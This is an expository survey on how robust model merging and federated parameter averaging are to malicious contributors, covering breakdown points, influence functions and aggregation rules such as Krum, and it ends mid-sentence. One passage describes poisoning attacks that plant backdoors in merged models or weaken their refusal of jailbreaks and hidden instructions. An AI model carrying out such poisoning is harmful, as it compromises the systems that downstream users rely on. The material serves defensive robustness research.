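# Robustness of model merging and parameter averaging to malicious contributors

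## How models from many contributors are combined, and what an attacker can send

Model merging and parameter averaging combine neural networks from several contributors into one. Each contributor trains a network on its own data and submits its parameters. A combiner then combines these parameters, most often by averaging them. Google has trained language models for its Android keyboard by averaging models trained on thousands of phones at a time. Strangers have pooled their graphics processors over the internet to train large language models from scratch. Other people download finished models from public repositories such as Hugging Face and merge them.

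A plain average includes every contribution without checking it, and a contributor may be faulty or hostile. Two older fields offer some protection. Robust statistics studies estimates that stay sensible when part of the data is bad, and Byzantine fault tolerance, a branch of computer science, studies systems that keep working when some of their parts misbehave arbitrarily. How much of that protection carries over to networks with millions or billions of parameters depends first on how the models are combined and what a hostile contributor can send.

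### Parameters, gradients and task vectors

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Listed in a fixed order, they form a vector with d entries. One of the digit-reading networks in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) has 199,210 parameters, and the language model in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) has 72 billion.

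Training adjusts the parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on some set of examples. The gradient of the loss is again a vector with d entries, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter grows. Training therefore steps the other way:

θ ← θ − α · gradient

Here θ is the parameter vector and the learning rate α scales the step. For a single parameter with loss (θ − 3)², the gradient at θ = 1 is −4, so a step with α = 0.1 moves θ to 1.4, closer to the best value of 3. Computing a real network's gradient over all the data takes too much computation, so each step estimates it from a small random batch, and these estimates scatter around the true gradient.

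An update is the change to the parameters that a contributor proposes. It can be a single gradient or the total change after many training steps. Fine-tuning means training a finished general-purpose model further on one job. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) called the total change from fine-tuning a task vector, which is the fine-tuned parameters minus those of the base model, entry by entry. Gradients, updates and task vectors are all lists of d numbers, so a combiner can average any of them in the same way.

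### Repeated aggregation

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual setup for distributed training, in which a central server holds the parameters and updates them in rounds. In each round, the server sends the current parameters to n workers, and each worker returns a gradient estimate from its share of the data. The server combines the n vectors into one using an aggregation rule, usually the mean or a variant of it, and uses the result to update the parameters.

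Federated learning puts the workers on devices that keep their data to themselves. In the procedure of McMahan and colleagues, federated averaging, the server picks a random fraction of the phones each round. Each phone takes a number of gradient steps from the shared model and sends back the model it arrives at, and the server averages these, giving more weight to phones with more training examples. (Since the examples stay on the phone, the server has to take their number on trust as well.)

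If every phone takes one step, averaging the models is the same as averaging the gradients, because each phone subtracts its own gradient from the same starting point. After several steps the two are no longer equivalent, and the average of two good networks is not guaranteed to be good. McMahan and colleagues tested this on pairs of networks trained to recognize digits, each on its own 600 images. The average was bad when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Both parameter averaging and model merging depend heavily on this shared starting point.

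The number of contributors varies widely. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that one of Google's English keyboard models used 6,500 devices in each round, for more than 8,616 rounds over 85 days. A Japanese model drew on 8.5 million different phones in 3,000 rounds. Covenant-72B averaged updates from 16.9 contributors per round, with a cap of 20. Anyone could join, but each contributor had to supply at least eight high-end processors. At least 70 took part, based on a count of identifiers on the blockchain that coordinated the run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound because identifiers can change hands, but that holds only if no party held several at once.

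*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a second open run, in which 330 contributor nodes produced an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days. The system logged 669 joins and 607 departures during the run. Each node held only one slice of the network, and nodes with the same slice stayed in sync by periodically averaging a small fraction of their parameters. For a malicious node, the relevant n is the number of copies of its own slice, which is much smaller than 330.

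### One-time merging

Merging does away with the rounds. Contributors hand over finished models, all fine-tuned from the same base, and whoever does the merging computes

merged model = base + Σ cᵢΔᵢ

where Δᵢ is the task vector of contributor i and cᵢ, the merging coefficient, sets how much of it goes in. If every cᵢ is 1/n, the formula reduces to the plain average of the n models. Ilharco and colleagues mostly used one coefficient for the whole sum and chose it by testing on held-out data, that is, examples kept back from training. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, a 2025 analysis of task arithmetic, gives each task vector its own coefficient, which can be any real number, so the merger can subtract a vector as well as add it. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) counts weight averaging and task-vector arithmetic among the main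 families of methods. Refinements such as TIES, which trims the vectors and settles conflicts of sign before combining them, start from the same ingredients.

This simple arithmetic works surprisingly well. With image classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues found that adding two task vectors kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialist models. Their best model combining all eight tasks kept 91.2%. The models must share an architecture, and in these experiments they also shared a base. This restriction is mild in practice, since in 2022 Hugging Face already held more than 3,000 models fine-tuned from one version of the language model BERT.

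The same paper shows how easily strangers' models can enter a merge. To improve a text classifier, Ilharco and colleagues found 427 candidate checkpoints on Hugging Face, tried adding each one's task vector to their own model, and kept whichever gave the highest accuracy on held-out data. They used no other selection criterion. The average gain over four tasks was half a percentage point.

### The two settings side by side

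| | Repeated aggregation | One-time merging |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors per combination | From under 20 to several thousand | Usually a handful |
| Number of combinations | Up to thousands of rounds | One |
| Honest contributions | Noisy estimates of much the same vector | Vectors for different tasks, often close to perpendicular |
| Weights | Fixed by the procedure | Chosen by the merger, often by trial |
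| What the combiner can inspect | Each update, or only their sum | Every submitted model in full |

Merging once and averaging over many rounds differ more in degree than in kind. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), three medical institutions trained a shared model with different numbers of rounds. The score was ROC-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When each institution trained alone for one full pass over its data and the combiner averaged the models once, the mean score was 0.767. Five rounds gave 0.779, and both ten and fifty gave 0.781. A single average can therefore come close to repeated averaging when all contributors work on the same task. The number of rounds matters more to an attacker, because each extra round brings another chance to influence the model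 but also lets honest contributors counteract earlier attacks, which they can't do after a one-time merge.

An unusual contribution is evidence of an attack only if honest contributions resemble one another. Workers who draw random batches from the same data send vectors that cluster around the true gradient. But Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are typically close to orthogonal, with more overlap only between related tasks such as reading digits and reading traffic signs. When models specialized for different tasks are merged, every honest vector therefore looks unusual compared with the others.

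Federated learning is weakest at inspecting individual contributions, and this is by design. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals the combined update of many phones to the server but no individual update. This protects users' privacy, but it also prevents the server from taking a median or discarding outliers, because it has no individual updates to compare.

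In Google's newer system, phones upload encrypted training data, and a program inside protected server hardware computes the gradients. A malicious phone can therefore no longer submit an arbitrary vector, but it can still submit arbitrary data. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that gradient attacks and data poisoning are equivalent. If so, the new design limits what an attacker can send but does not prevent attacks.

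### Why the plain mean fails

Blanchard and colleagues proved that one malicious contributor among n can force the mean to any value t. The contributor sends nt minus the sum of the other contributions, so the total is nt and the mean is t.

Suppose four honest contributors send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which add up to 4.2, and a fifth wants the average to be −1. The fifth sends 5 × (−1) − 4.2 = −9.2, so the five numbers sum to −5 and their mean is −1, even though every honest value is close to 1. For a model with d parameters, the attacker does this calculation for each one. Fixed unequal weights do not prevent the attack. The proof covers any weighted sum in which the attacker's weight is not zero, including the merging formula, because the attacker can divide by that weight.

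The attacker needs less exact knowledge of the other contributions than the formula suggests, because the mean divides any error in the guess by n. An attacker who guesses the honest sum at 4.0 instead of 4.2 sends −9.0 and gets an average of −0.96 rather than the intended −1. The main difficulty is the size of the change the attacker must make. To shift the mean by one unit, a lone contributor has to change its own update by n units, or 6,500 in a round of Google's keyboard training. A server that saw the individual updates would almost certainly notice, but with secure aggregation and no other checks, it sees only the total.

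The obvious first defense is to limit the size of each contribution. Covenant-72B used a version of this, rescaling submissions relative to their median length so that none could dominate. In the example above, a cap at the median magnitude of 1.1 turns the −9.2 into −1.1. The average is then 0.6, compared with an honest mean of 1.05. The attacker can still shift the result, though no longer choose it, and in repeated aggregation can shift it again in the next round.

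### What the attacker knows

Researchers call a contributor Byzantine if it may send anything. Nancy Lynch recalls in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025) that the underlying problem came from aircraft altimeters, one of which might fail. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease recast it as a story about generals camped around an enemy city, who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. Lamport's note on the paper says the generals were originally Albanian, until a colleague pointed out that Albanians might object.

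*Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) treats Byzantine failure as the most general kind of fault, which includes temporary machine malfunctions as well as malicious behavior. The standard threat model assumes the worst case, in which f of the n contributors are malicious and the combiner does not know which. The malicious contributors know the aggregation rule, see what the honest ones send, and coordinate with each other. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the server is reliable and that honest workers send independent, unbiased estimates of the same gradient.

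Colluding attackers can defeat some rules that withstand a single attacker. One such rule picks the submitted vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that it fails against two attackers, because one can drag the centre of the whole group away from the honest vectors while the other submits a vector at the new centre, which the rule then selects.

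The merging literature usually assumes a weaker attacker. *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) assumes a single malicious model on a public platform. The attacker does not know the merging algorithm, the coefficients or which other models will be merged, and so cannot aim for an exact result as the attacker in the proof about the mean can. The defender can examine every submitted task vector. A guarantee against fully informed, colluding attackers would also cover this case, provided its other assumptions hold, but the assumption that honest contributions resemble each other is the doubtful one here.

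### What the attacker wants

An attacker's crudest aim is to ruin the model, by stopping training from converging or by severely reducing the merged network's accuracy. Any ordinary test reveals this damage, so someone who tests candidate models on held-out data would leave the harmful one out. This attack therefore mainly threatens long training runs, where contributions arrive every few minutes and undoing the damage takes a lot of time and compute.

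A network with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, and then it does what the attacker chose. Experimenters measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the attacker gets the intended behaviour. Accuracy on clean inputs can stay high, and an attacker who wants others to download the model has good reason to keep it high. A bound on how far the combined parameters lie from the mean of the honest contributors' parameters fairly directly limits how much an attacker can damage overall accuracy. Its effect on backdoors is much less clear, because a backdoor needs to change the network's answers on only a few inputs.

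An attacker can also weaken a model's safety behaviour. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and users get round the refusals with specially worded prompts known as jailbreaks. A malicious task vector can make the merged model more likely to comply with jailbreaks, or with instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document the model reads. Because this weakness needs no secret trigger, it is easier to find than a backdoor, and testers can measure it before release with a set of harmful prompts. However, anyone can exploit it, not just the attacker.

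## Breakdown points and influence functions, and what each one promises

A single contributor can set the mean to any value, so the obvious alternative is a rule that gives extreme values less weight. The simplest is the median, which is the middle value of the sorted numbers, or the midpoint of the two middle values if their count is even. Statisticians measure how well such a rule resists bad data in several ways, and a rule can do very well on one measure and poorly on another.

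Suppose five honest contributors send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the mean and the median are both 1.0. Then attackers join, and each sends 1000.

| Attackers | Malicious fraction ε | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 167.5 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2/7 | 286.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 375.6 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 4/9 | 445.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 500.5 | 500.6 |

A single attacker is enough to ruin the mean. The median rises slowly to 1.2 with four attackers, then jumps to 500.6, halfway between the largest honest value and 1000. If the attackers sent a million instead, only the last entry in the median column would change, rising to about half a million.

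### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of malicious values that can push a result arbitrarily far from the honest one. Frank Hampel introduced it in his 1968 thesis for infinitely large samples. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, credit the finite-sample version to David Donoho and Peter Huber. In that version, an attacker replaces k of n values with anything, and the breakdown point is the smallest k/n that lets the attacker move the result without limit.

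With n contributors, the breakdown point of the mean is 1/n, since one malicious value is enough to move it arbitrarily far. For the median it is ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. The median therefore breaks at five malicious contributors whether the total is nine or ten. This matches the table, even though the attackers there joined the honest contributors instead of replacing them.

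These fractions matter most when n is small, as it usually is in a merge. The median of two models is their mean, so one malicious model breaks it. The median tolerates one malicious model out of three or four, and two out of five. Huber (2009) considers the breakdown point most useful in small samples in *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures*, because a large and heavily contaminated sample may hold enough data to study the contamination.

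A rule's breakdown point is at most one half if adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to the result, as it does for an ordinary average. Suppose five contributors send values near 1 and five others send the same values plus 1000. A robust rule must return something near 1 if the first group is honest and something near 1001 if the second is. The submitted values are identical in both cases, so the rule fails in at least one of them. Davies and Gather prove the general result with a similar argument. The bound covers only rules that use nothing besides the submitted values, and the tolerable fraction is even lower when honest contributors differ from one another.

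A breakdown point of one half guarantees that the error is bounded as long as attackers are in the minority, but not that it is small. In the example, four attackers shift the median by 0.2, which is as far as the most extreme honest contributor lies from the centre. This is a serious limitation for neural networks, because errors in the parameters can make a network useless long before they grow without bound.

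Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, close part of this gap by asking what fraction of the values an attacker must replace to move the result by a chosen amount. With the five honest values, replacing one can move the median by 0.1, replacing two can move it by 0.2, and any larger shift requires replacing three. They also define the reverse quantity, the m-sensitivity, as the largest shift that m replacements can produce.

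A combiner can calculate the m-sensitivity from the submissions it receives, without knowing which are honest. Suppose it receives the five honest values and one 1000, and is confident that at most one of the six contributors is malicious. The median is 1.05, and changing any one of the six values can move it no lower than 0.95 and no higher than 1.15. The median would therefore have been in that range if the sixth contributor had been honest. This guarantee is much more useful than a breakdown point, but it depends on guessing the number of attackers correctly.

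### The influence function and the sensitivity curve

The influence function describes the opposite extreme, a tiny amount of contamination. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors*, write it as

IF(z) = lim (ε → 0) [T((1 − ε)F + εδ_z) − T(F)] / ε

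Here F is the distribution of honest values, T(F) is the rule's result on F, and δ_z is the distribution with all its weight on the single value z. The formula divides the change in the result by ε, the small share of contamination at z mixed into F.

The mean of the mixture is (1 − ε)μ + εz, where μ is the mean of the honest contributions, so the mean's influence function is z − μ, which grows without limit as z moves away from μ. For Gaussian (bell-curve) data, the median's influence function is √(π/2), or about 1.25, standard deviations in the direction of z, however far away z is.

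With a finite number of contributors, the corresponding tool is the sensitivity curve, which Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2024), in *Sensitivity Curve Maximization*, trace to the statistician John Tukey:

SC(z) = N(agg(Y ∪ z) − agg(Y))

Y is the set of honest values, agg is the aggregation rule, and N is the number of contributors including the new one. Multiplying by N offsets the new contributor's 1/N share of the total. In the example N is 6, so an attacker who sends 1000 produces a sensitivity of 6 × 166.5 = 999 under the mean and 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 under the median.

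The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of the influence function over all z. The sensitivity curve's largest absolute value is infinite for the mean and 0.3 for the median in this example, since any z of 1.1 or more has the same effect on the median.

The median limits the effect of an enormous value, but it reacts more strongly than the mean to small deviations near the centre. Between 0.9 and 1.1, its sensitivity curve has a slope of 3, while the mean's has a slope of 1 everywhere. A sixth contributor who sends 1.1 moves the median by 0.05 but the mean by only 0.017. The mean moves further than the median once the sixth value exceeds 1.3.

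Some rules ignore distant values. A rule's rejection point is the distance beyond which a contribution has no effect, and neither the mean nor the median has a finite one. One rule that does discards every value more than 0.5 from the median and averages the rest. In the example, it discards the 1000 and returns exactly 1.0. But if the attacker sends 1.5, the rule keeps that value and the result moves to 1.083, which is further than the attacker could move the median.

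Croux and Haesbroeck, in *Maxbias Curves of Robust Location Estimators based on Subranges*, found the same pattern in a more established rule, the midpoint of the shortest interval that contains half the values. Very distant contamination has no effect on this midpoint, but less extreme contamination can shift it considerably. The most harmful submission therefore looks fairly ordinary, and Schroth and colleagues show that attackers can search the sensitivity curve for it.

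Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, recalls that he introduced the breakdown point to indicate how far from clean data one could trust the influence function, which is a first derivative and so gives only a linear approximation. His rule of thumb is that the approximation is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. Huber (2009) is more cautious. He warns that a limited gross-error sensitivity does not guarantee stability even close to clean data, and recommends at least checking the breakdown point as well.

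### The other influence function

Machine-learning researchers also use the name "influence function" for a method that applies the same mathematics to a different question, tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. For parameters that minimize an average loss, the formula of Marusic and colleagues gives the influence of one training example as the gradient of the loss on that example, multiplied by the negative inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. This estimates how giving the example more weight would change the parameters, and researchers can use it to estimate how the model's answer to a particular input would change.

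When influence functions are applied to training data, the data points are training examples and the estimator is the entire training process. In aggregation, each data point is a contributor's whole submission and the estimator is the rule that combines them. Training-data influence is also usually used to rank examples already in the data set, whereas robustness depends on the worst submission anyone could send. A combiner who never sees the contributors' data can still calculate a sensitivity curve, but not the influence of a contributor's individual training examples.

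The two uses sometimes overlap. Ke and Avella Medina cite machine-learning work that uses influence functions to approximate the worst shift that a given amount of contamination can cause.

### The maximum-bias curve

For the malicious fractions between almost none and breakdown, statisticians use the maximum-bias curve:

B(ε) = largest |T((1 − ε)F + εH) − T(F)| over all distributions H

H is whatever the attackers choose to send, so B(ε) is the worst error they can cause when they make up a fraction ε of contributors. The breakdown point is the fraction at which B(ε) becomes infinite. The slope of B(ε) at zero is the gross-error sensitivity, at least for the well-behaved rules that *Efficiency Constrained Bias Robust Estimation of Location* (Martin and Zamar, 1991) studies.

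The median's curve for Gaussian data takes one line to derive. Measure values in honest standard deviations from the honest centre, and suppose that all the attackers send huge positive numbers. The median m is the point with half of all values below it. Only honest values lie there, so (1 − ε)Φ(m) = 1/2, where Φ(m) is the share of a standard Gaussian distribution that lies below m. Therefore

B(ε) = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε)))

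This gives a maximum bias of about 0.14 standard deviations when 10% of contributors are malicious, 0.32 at 20% and 0.97 at 40%, and the bias becomes infinite at 50%. The formula assumes a very large sample, but it is close even in the five-value example. For four attackers out of nine contributors, it gives 1.28 standard deviations, and the actual shift of 0.2 is 1.26 times the sample standard deviation of the honest values.

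The influence function's linear approximation, 1.25ε, gives 0.125, 0.25 and 0.50 for the same three fractions. It is about a tenth too low at ε = 0.10 and half the true figure at ε = 0.40. At a quarter of the breakdown point (ε = 0.125) it is 13% too low, so Hampel's rule of thumb slightly overstates the range over which the approximation is accurate for the median.

Martin and Zamar cite Huber's 1964 proof that, in this setting, the median has the smallest maximum bias of any rule whose output shifts with the data. Whichever such rule the combiner picks, a malicious ten percent of contributors can therefore cause an error of at least 0.14 standard deviations. Adding contributors doesn't lower this minimum if the malicious fraction stays the same.

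Rules with the same breakdown point can have very different curves. Croux and Haesbroeck compare the 25% trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the values and averages the rest, with the midpoint of the two values that cut off those quarters (the quartiles). Both break down at 25%. With 20% malicious contributors and Gaussian data, their formulas give a maximum bias of 0.37 standard deviations for the trimmed mean, 0.52 for the midpoint and 0.32 for the median. The trimmed mean's maximum bias is still only 0.55 when exactly a quarter of the values are malicious, but it is unlimited above that, so a rule with a modest bias at one malicious fraction can fail completely at a slightly higher one.

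### The cost on clean data

The median has the smallest worst-case error, but there is reason to use other rules because the median wastes information when everyone is honest. Statisticians measure this by efficiency, the variance of the mean divided by the variance of the rule, both on clean Gaussian data. The median's efficiency in large samples is 2/π, or about 64%, so a median of 100 honest values is about as precise as a mean of 64.

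The influence function explains this loss. In large samples, a rule's variance is the average squared influence of an honest value, divided by n. An honest value's influence on the mean is its distance from the centre, which has an average square of 1 when measured in standard deviations. Every honest value has an influence of about 1.25 on the median, in one direction or the other, and the square of that is π/2. The median limits the influence of distant values but gives too much to values near the centre, where most honest values lie.

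Schroth and colleagues describe two extremes of the trade-off between efficiency and robustness. The mean has the highest efficiency but infinite gross-error sensitivity, while a rule that ignores every contribution has zero sensitivity and zero efficiency.

Huber's estimator is a compromise between the mean and the median. It finds the value from which all contributions' deviations sum to zero, after reducing any deviation larger than a chosen cap to the cap. With a cap of 0.3, one attacker in the example moves the result to 1.06 and four move it to 1.3, compared with 1.05 and 1.2 for the median. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that rules of this type have a breakdown point of one half, the same as the median's.

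This compromise sacrifices little robustness. Martin and Zamar looked for the rule with the smallest maximum bias at each level of efficiency and found that it is almost identical to Huber's. Accepting a maximum bias 10% above the median's raises efficiency from 64% to between 85% and 90%. Croux and Haesbroeck favour the 25% trimmed mean, which is 84% efficient and easier to calculate. A Huber estimator with the same efficiency has nearly the same maximum bias up to 25% contamination and keeps working at higher levels.

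The number of contributors determines whether efficiency or worst-case bias matters more, because random error shrinks as that number grows and bias does not. In a round with 6,500 phones, the median's random error is about 0.016 standard deviations, while 10% malicious phones can add a bias of 0.14. In a round with 17 contributors, the random error is about 0.3, and a single attacker can add a bias of only about 0.08. A small open training run therefore has more to gain from an efficient rule in any one round. Over many rounds, bias becomes more important because random errors partly cancel, while an attacker can push in the same direction every time.

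### From single numbers to vectors

The definitions carry over to vectors almost unchanged. Marusic and colleagues define the breakdown point for vectors by replacing the absolute value of the difference between two results with its length. *The Influence Function and Maximum Bias of Tukey's Median* (Chen and Tyler, 2002) does the same for gross-error sensitivity and maximum bias. The influence function and the sensitivity curve become vectors, with a direction as well as a length. The breakdown point, gross-error sensitivity and maximum bias use only length, so they do not distinguish between two shifts of equal length, even if one has no noticeable effect on a network and the other installs a backdoor.

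Vectors have no natural order, so the median can be extended to them in more than one way. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately and keeps the breakdown point of one half. But attackers can shift every parameter at once, and Chen and Tyler show that for d-dimensional Gaussian data with equal spread in every direction, the coordinate-wise median's maximum bias is √d times the one-dimensional figure.

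The coordinate-wise median depends on the choice of axes. If all the submitted vectors are rotated, the median of each coordinate is taken and the result is rotated back, the answer is generally different. Statisticians often prefer affine-equivariant rules, whose result changes in the same way as the data when the data are rotated, stretched or sheared. Tukey's median, one such rule, has a breakdown point of one third for symmetric distributions in any number of dimensions.

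That figure assumes many more data points than dimensions. Davies and Gather show what can happen otherwise, using three points at the corners of an equilateral triangle. By symmetry, an affine-equivariant rule must return the triangle's centroid. If one corner moves far away, the new triangle is an affine transformation of the original, so the rule must return the new centroid, which moves with the corner. One malicious point in three can therefore move the result without limit, and in k dimensions one point in k + 1 is enough.

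A neural network almost always has far more parameters than contributors, so the submitted vectors nearly always form the corners of a simplex, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a triangle. The same symmetry argument then applies to every set of submissions, and the only affine-equivariant rule is the plain mean. A robust rule for networks therefore has to give up affine equivariance and rely on particular coordinates or a particular measure of distance. Hampel also thought this reasonable in practice, because gross errors in real data often affect single coordinates.

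## Aggregation rules with proved error bounds

Every rule in this section takes n submitted vectors of d entries each and returns one vector of the same length. Some rules treat each parameter separately, and others compare whole vectors by distance. To compare the rules, suppose five honest contributors again send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which have a mean of 1.0. The attacker now sends 1.29 instead of 1000, because a value close to the honest ones causes a larger error in several of these rules.

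Most of the rules also require the combiner to choose f, an upper limit on the number of malicious contributors, because the true number is unknown. If the limit is too low, the guarantees no longer apply, and if it is too high, the combiner discards honest contributions.

### Rules that treat each parameter separately

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately, so its result usually matches no single submission. The rule doesn't need f as an input, works whenever fewer than half the contributors are malicious, and takes on the order of dn operations, like a plain average. In the example, it returns 1.05.

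The trimmed mean discards the f smallest and f largest values of each parameter and averages the remaining n − 2f. With f = 1 it discards 0.8 and 1.29 and also returns 1.05. It too works for any f below n/2, but sorting raises the running time to about dn log n. A contributor's value can be discarded for one parameter and kept for the next, so there is no need to identify who is malicious. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed gradient descent with each of these two rules in place of the mean.

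### Rules that compare whole vectors

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the submissions. (The mean minimizes the total squared distance.) An attacker gains nothing by moving a submission further from the geometric median along the same line, because the result doesn't change. Unlike the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median doesn't depend on the choice of axes, though the two are the same when there is only one parameter. No formula gives the geometric median in general, so the combiner approximates it in about dn + d/a² operations, where a is the error it accepts. The rule works for any f below n/2.

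Krum scores each submission by adding up its n − f − 1 smallest squared distances to the others, then returns the lowest-scoring submission unchanged. The original version by Blanchard and colleagues added up only n − f − 2 distances and needed n > 2f + 2, whereas the version here needs only n > 2f.

In the example, Krum returns 1.1. The attacker's submission scores 0.28, much too high to be selected, but it is close enough to 1.1 to lower that submission's score to 0.096, just below the true centre's 0.100. Krum also wastes information when all contributors are honest, since its result is as noisy as a single contributor's vector.

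MultiKrum reduces this waste by averaging the m submissions with the lowest scores, often with m = n − f. Here it averages five of the six. The honest 0.8 has a score of 0.30, slightly higher than the attacker's, so MultiKrum drops 0.8, keeps the attacker's 1.29 and returns 1.098.

Krum and MultiKrum both take about dn² operations, because the combiner has to compare every pair of submissions. That would mean 136 comparisons for the 17 or so contributors in a round of Covenant-72B, and 21 million for a round with 6,500 phones.

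### Rules built on other rules

Bulyan combines both approaches. As *FedGraM* (2025) describes it, the combiner runs a rule such as Krum, moves the submission nearest to the result onto a shortlist, and repeats this with the remaining submissions until the shortlist has n − 2f vectors. Then, for each parameter, it averages the n − 4f shortlisted values closest to their median. This second stage guards against vectors that are close to the others overall but far off in one parameter. Bouhata and colleagues report that Bulyan limits an attacker's leeway to the order of 1/√d.

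In exchange, the rule tolerates fewer attackers. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), which uses a slightly shorter shortlist, requires n ≥ 4f + 3. Ten contributors are therefore enough to tolerate one attacker but not two, and the six in the example are too few to tolerate any. The combiner can reuse the distances from the first run of Krum, so the running time is still about dn² when d is much larger than n.

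*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) applies nearest-neighbour mixing before a rule such as Krum or the median. Mixing replaces each submission with the average of the n − f submissions nearest to it, counting itself. It works for f below n/2 and takes about dn² operations. In the example, three of the five honest values become 1.0 and the other two become 1.098. Their standard deviation falls from 0.14 to 0.05, which gives an attacker a narrower range in which to go unnoticed, but their mean moves from 1.0 to 1.04 because some of the averages include the attacker's value.

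### The robustness coefficient

To compare these rules, Allouah and colleagues introduced (f, κ)-robustness. A rule F has this property if, for all possible submissions x₁, …, xₙ and every group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

where x̄_S is the mean of the group and the sum runs over its members. If S is the honest group, the left side is the squared bias and the right side is κ times the honest contributors' total variance. The inequality has to hold for every S because any n − f of the submissions could be the honest ones. It involves no probabilities, so it doesn't matter whether honest values follow a bell curve.

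A rule that satisfies the inequality with κ = 3 also satisfies it with κ = 5, so knowing one valid κ for each rule isn't enough to rank them. Bareilles and colleagues define κ* as the smallest κ for which a rule satisfies the inequality. It equals the largest ratio of the rule's squared error to the variance of the honest submissions, over all possible submissions. The square root of κ* is therefore the rule's largest possible error, measured in standard deviations of the honest submissions.

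No rule can have a κ* below f/(n − 2f). The proof uses one set of submissions that can be explained in two ways. Suppose n = 10 and f = 2, with eight contributors sending 0 and two sending 1.

- If the two who sent 1 are malicious, the honest values are all 0 and have no variance. A rule with a finite κ* must then return exactly 0.
- If two of those who sent 0 are malicious, the honest values are six 0s and two 1s, with mean 0.25 and variance 0.1875. The rule sees the same submissions and still returns 0, so its squared bias is 0.0625, a third of the variance.

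In general, the second case has squared bias f²/(n − f)² and variance f(n − 2f)/(n − f)², so the ratio of squared bias to variance is f/(n − 2f). With two attackers among ten, every rule can therefore be wrong by 0.58 honest standard deviations. The attackers in the second case are inconspicuous because they match the majority, and the rule treats an honest minority as the attackers.

### How close the rules come to the limit

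Allouah and colleagues proved that the trimmed mean's coefficient is at most 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)², which is 2.67 for n = 10 and f = 2. For both medians, they proved an upper bound of 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)², which is 7.1 for the same n and f. Bareilles and colleagues list the exact coefficients of these three rules as open problems, but a short argument gives them for the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median, which treat each parameter separately.

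For a single parameter, raising a submitted value never lowers the trimmed mean, so the attackers push it up furthest by all sending values above the honest ones. The combiner then discards the f attackers' values and the f lowest honest values, and averages the remaining n − 2f honest values. If this average lies a distance a above the mean of all the honest values, the f discarded honest values must lie, on average, a(n − 2f)/f below that mean. This makes the variance of the honest values at least a²(n − 2f)/f, so a² is at most f/(n − 2f) times the variance. The same bound holds when the attackers push the result down, and summing over all parameters preserves it. The trimmed mean's κ* is therefore exactly f/(n − 2f), which is the lowest possible.

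The median does worse, with a κ* of 1 when two of ten contributors are attackers. If both attackers send high values, the median lies midway between the fifth and sixth smallest of the eight honest values. It therefore can't exceed the average of the four largest honest values, which is at most one standard deviation above the honest mean. The median reaches that limit when four honest contributors send −1 and four send 1.

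| Rule | Attackers tolerated | Approximate cost | κ* for n = 10, f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | f < n/2 | dn | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | f < n/2 | dn log n | 0.33 |
| Geometric median | f < n/2 | dn + d/a² | 1 to 7.1 |
| Krum | f < n/2 | dn² | 1 to 7.8 |
| MultiKrum, m = n − f | f < n/2 | dn² | 1.3 to 4.4 |
| Bulyan | f ≤ (n − 3)/4 | dn² | Needs n ≥ 11 |
| Mixing, then coordinate-wise median | f < n/2 | dn² | 0.33 to 4 |

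The ranges for Krum and MultiKrum come from Bareilles and colleagues. Krum's upper bound is (√2 + 1)²(n − f)/(n − 2f). The proof uses the fact that the submission Krum selects can't score higher than the average honest submission, and that at least n − 2f of the submissions nearest to it are honest. If it were far from all the honest vectors, its score would be too high.

For MultiKrum with m = n − f, the upper bound is

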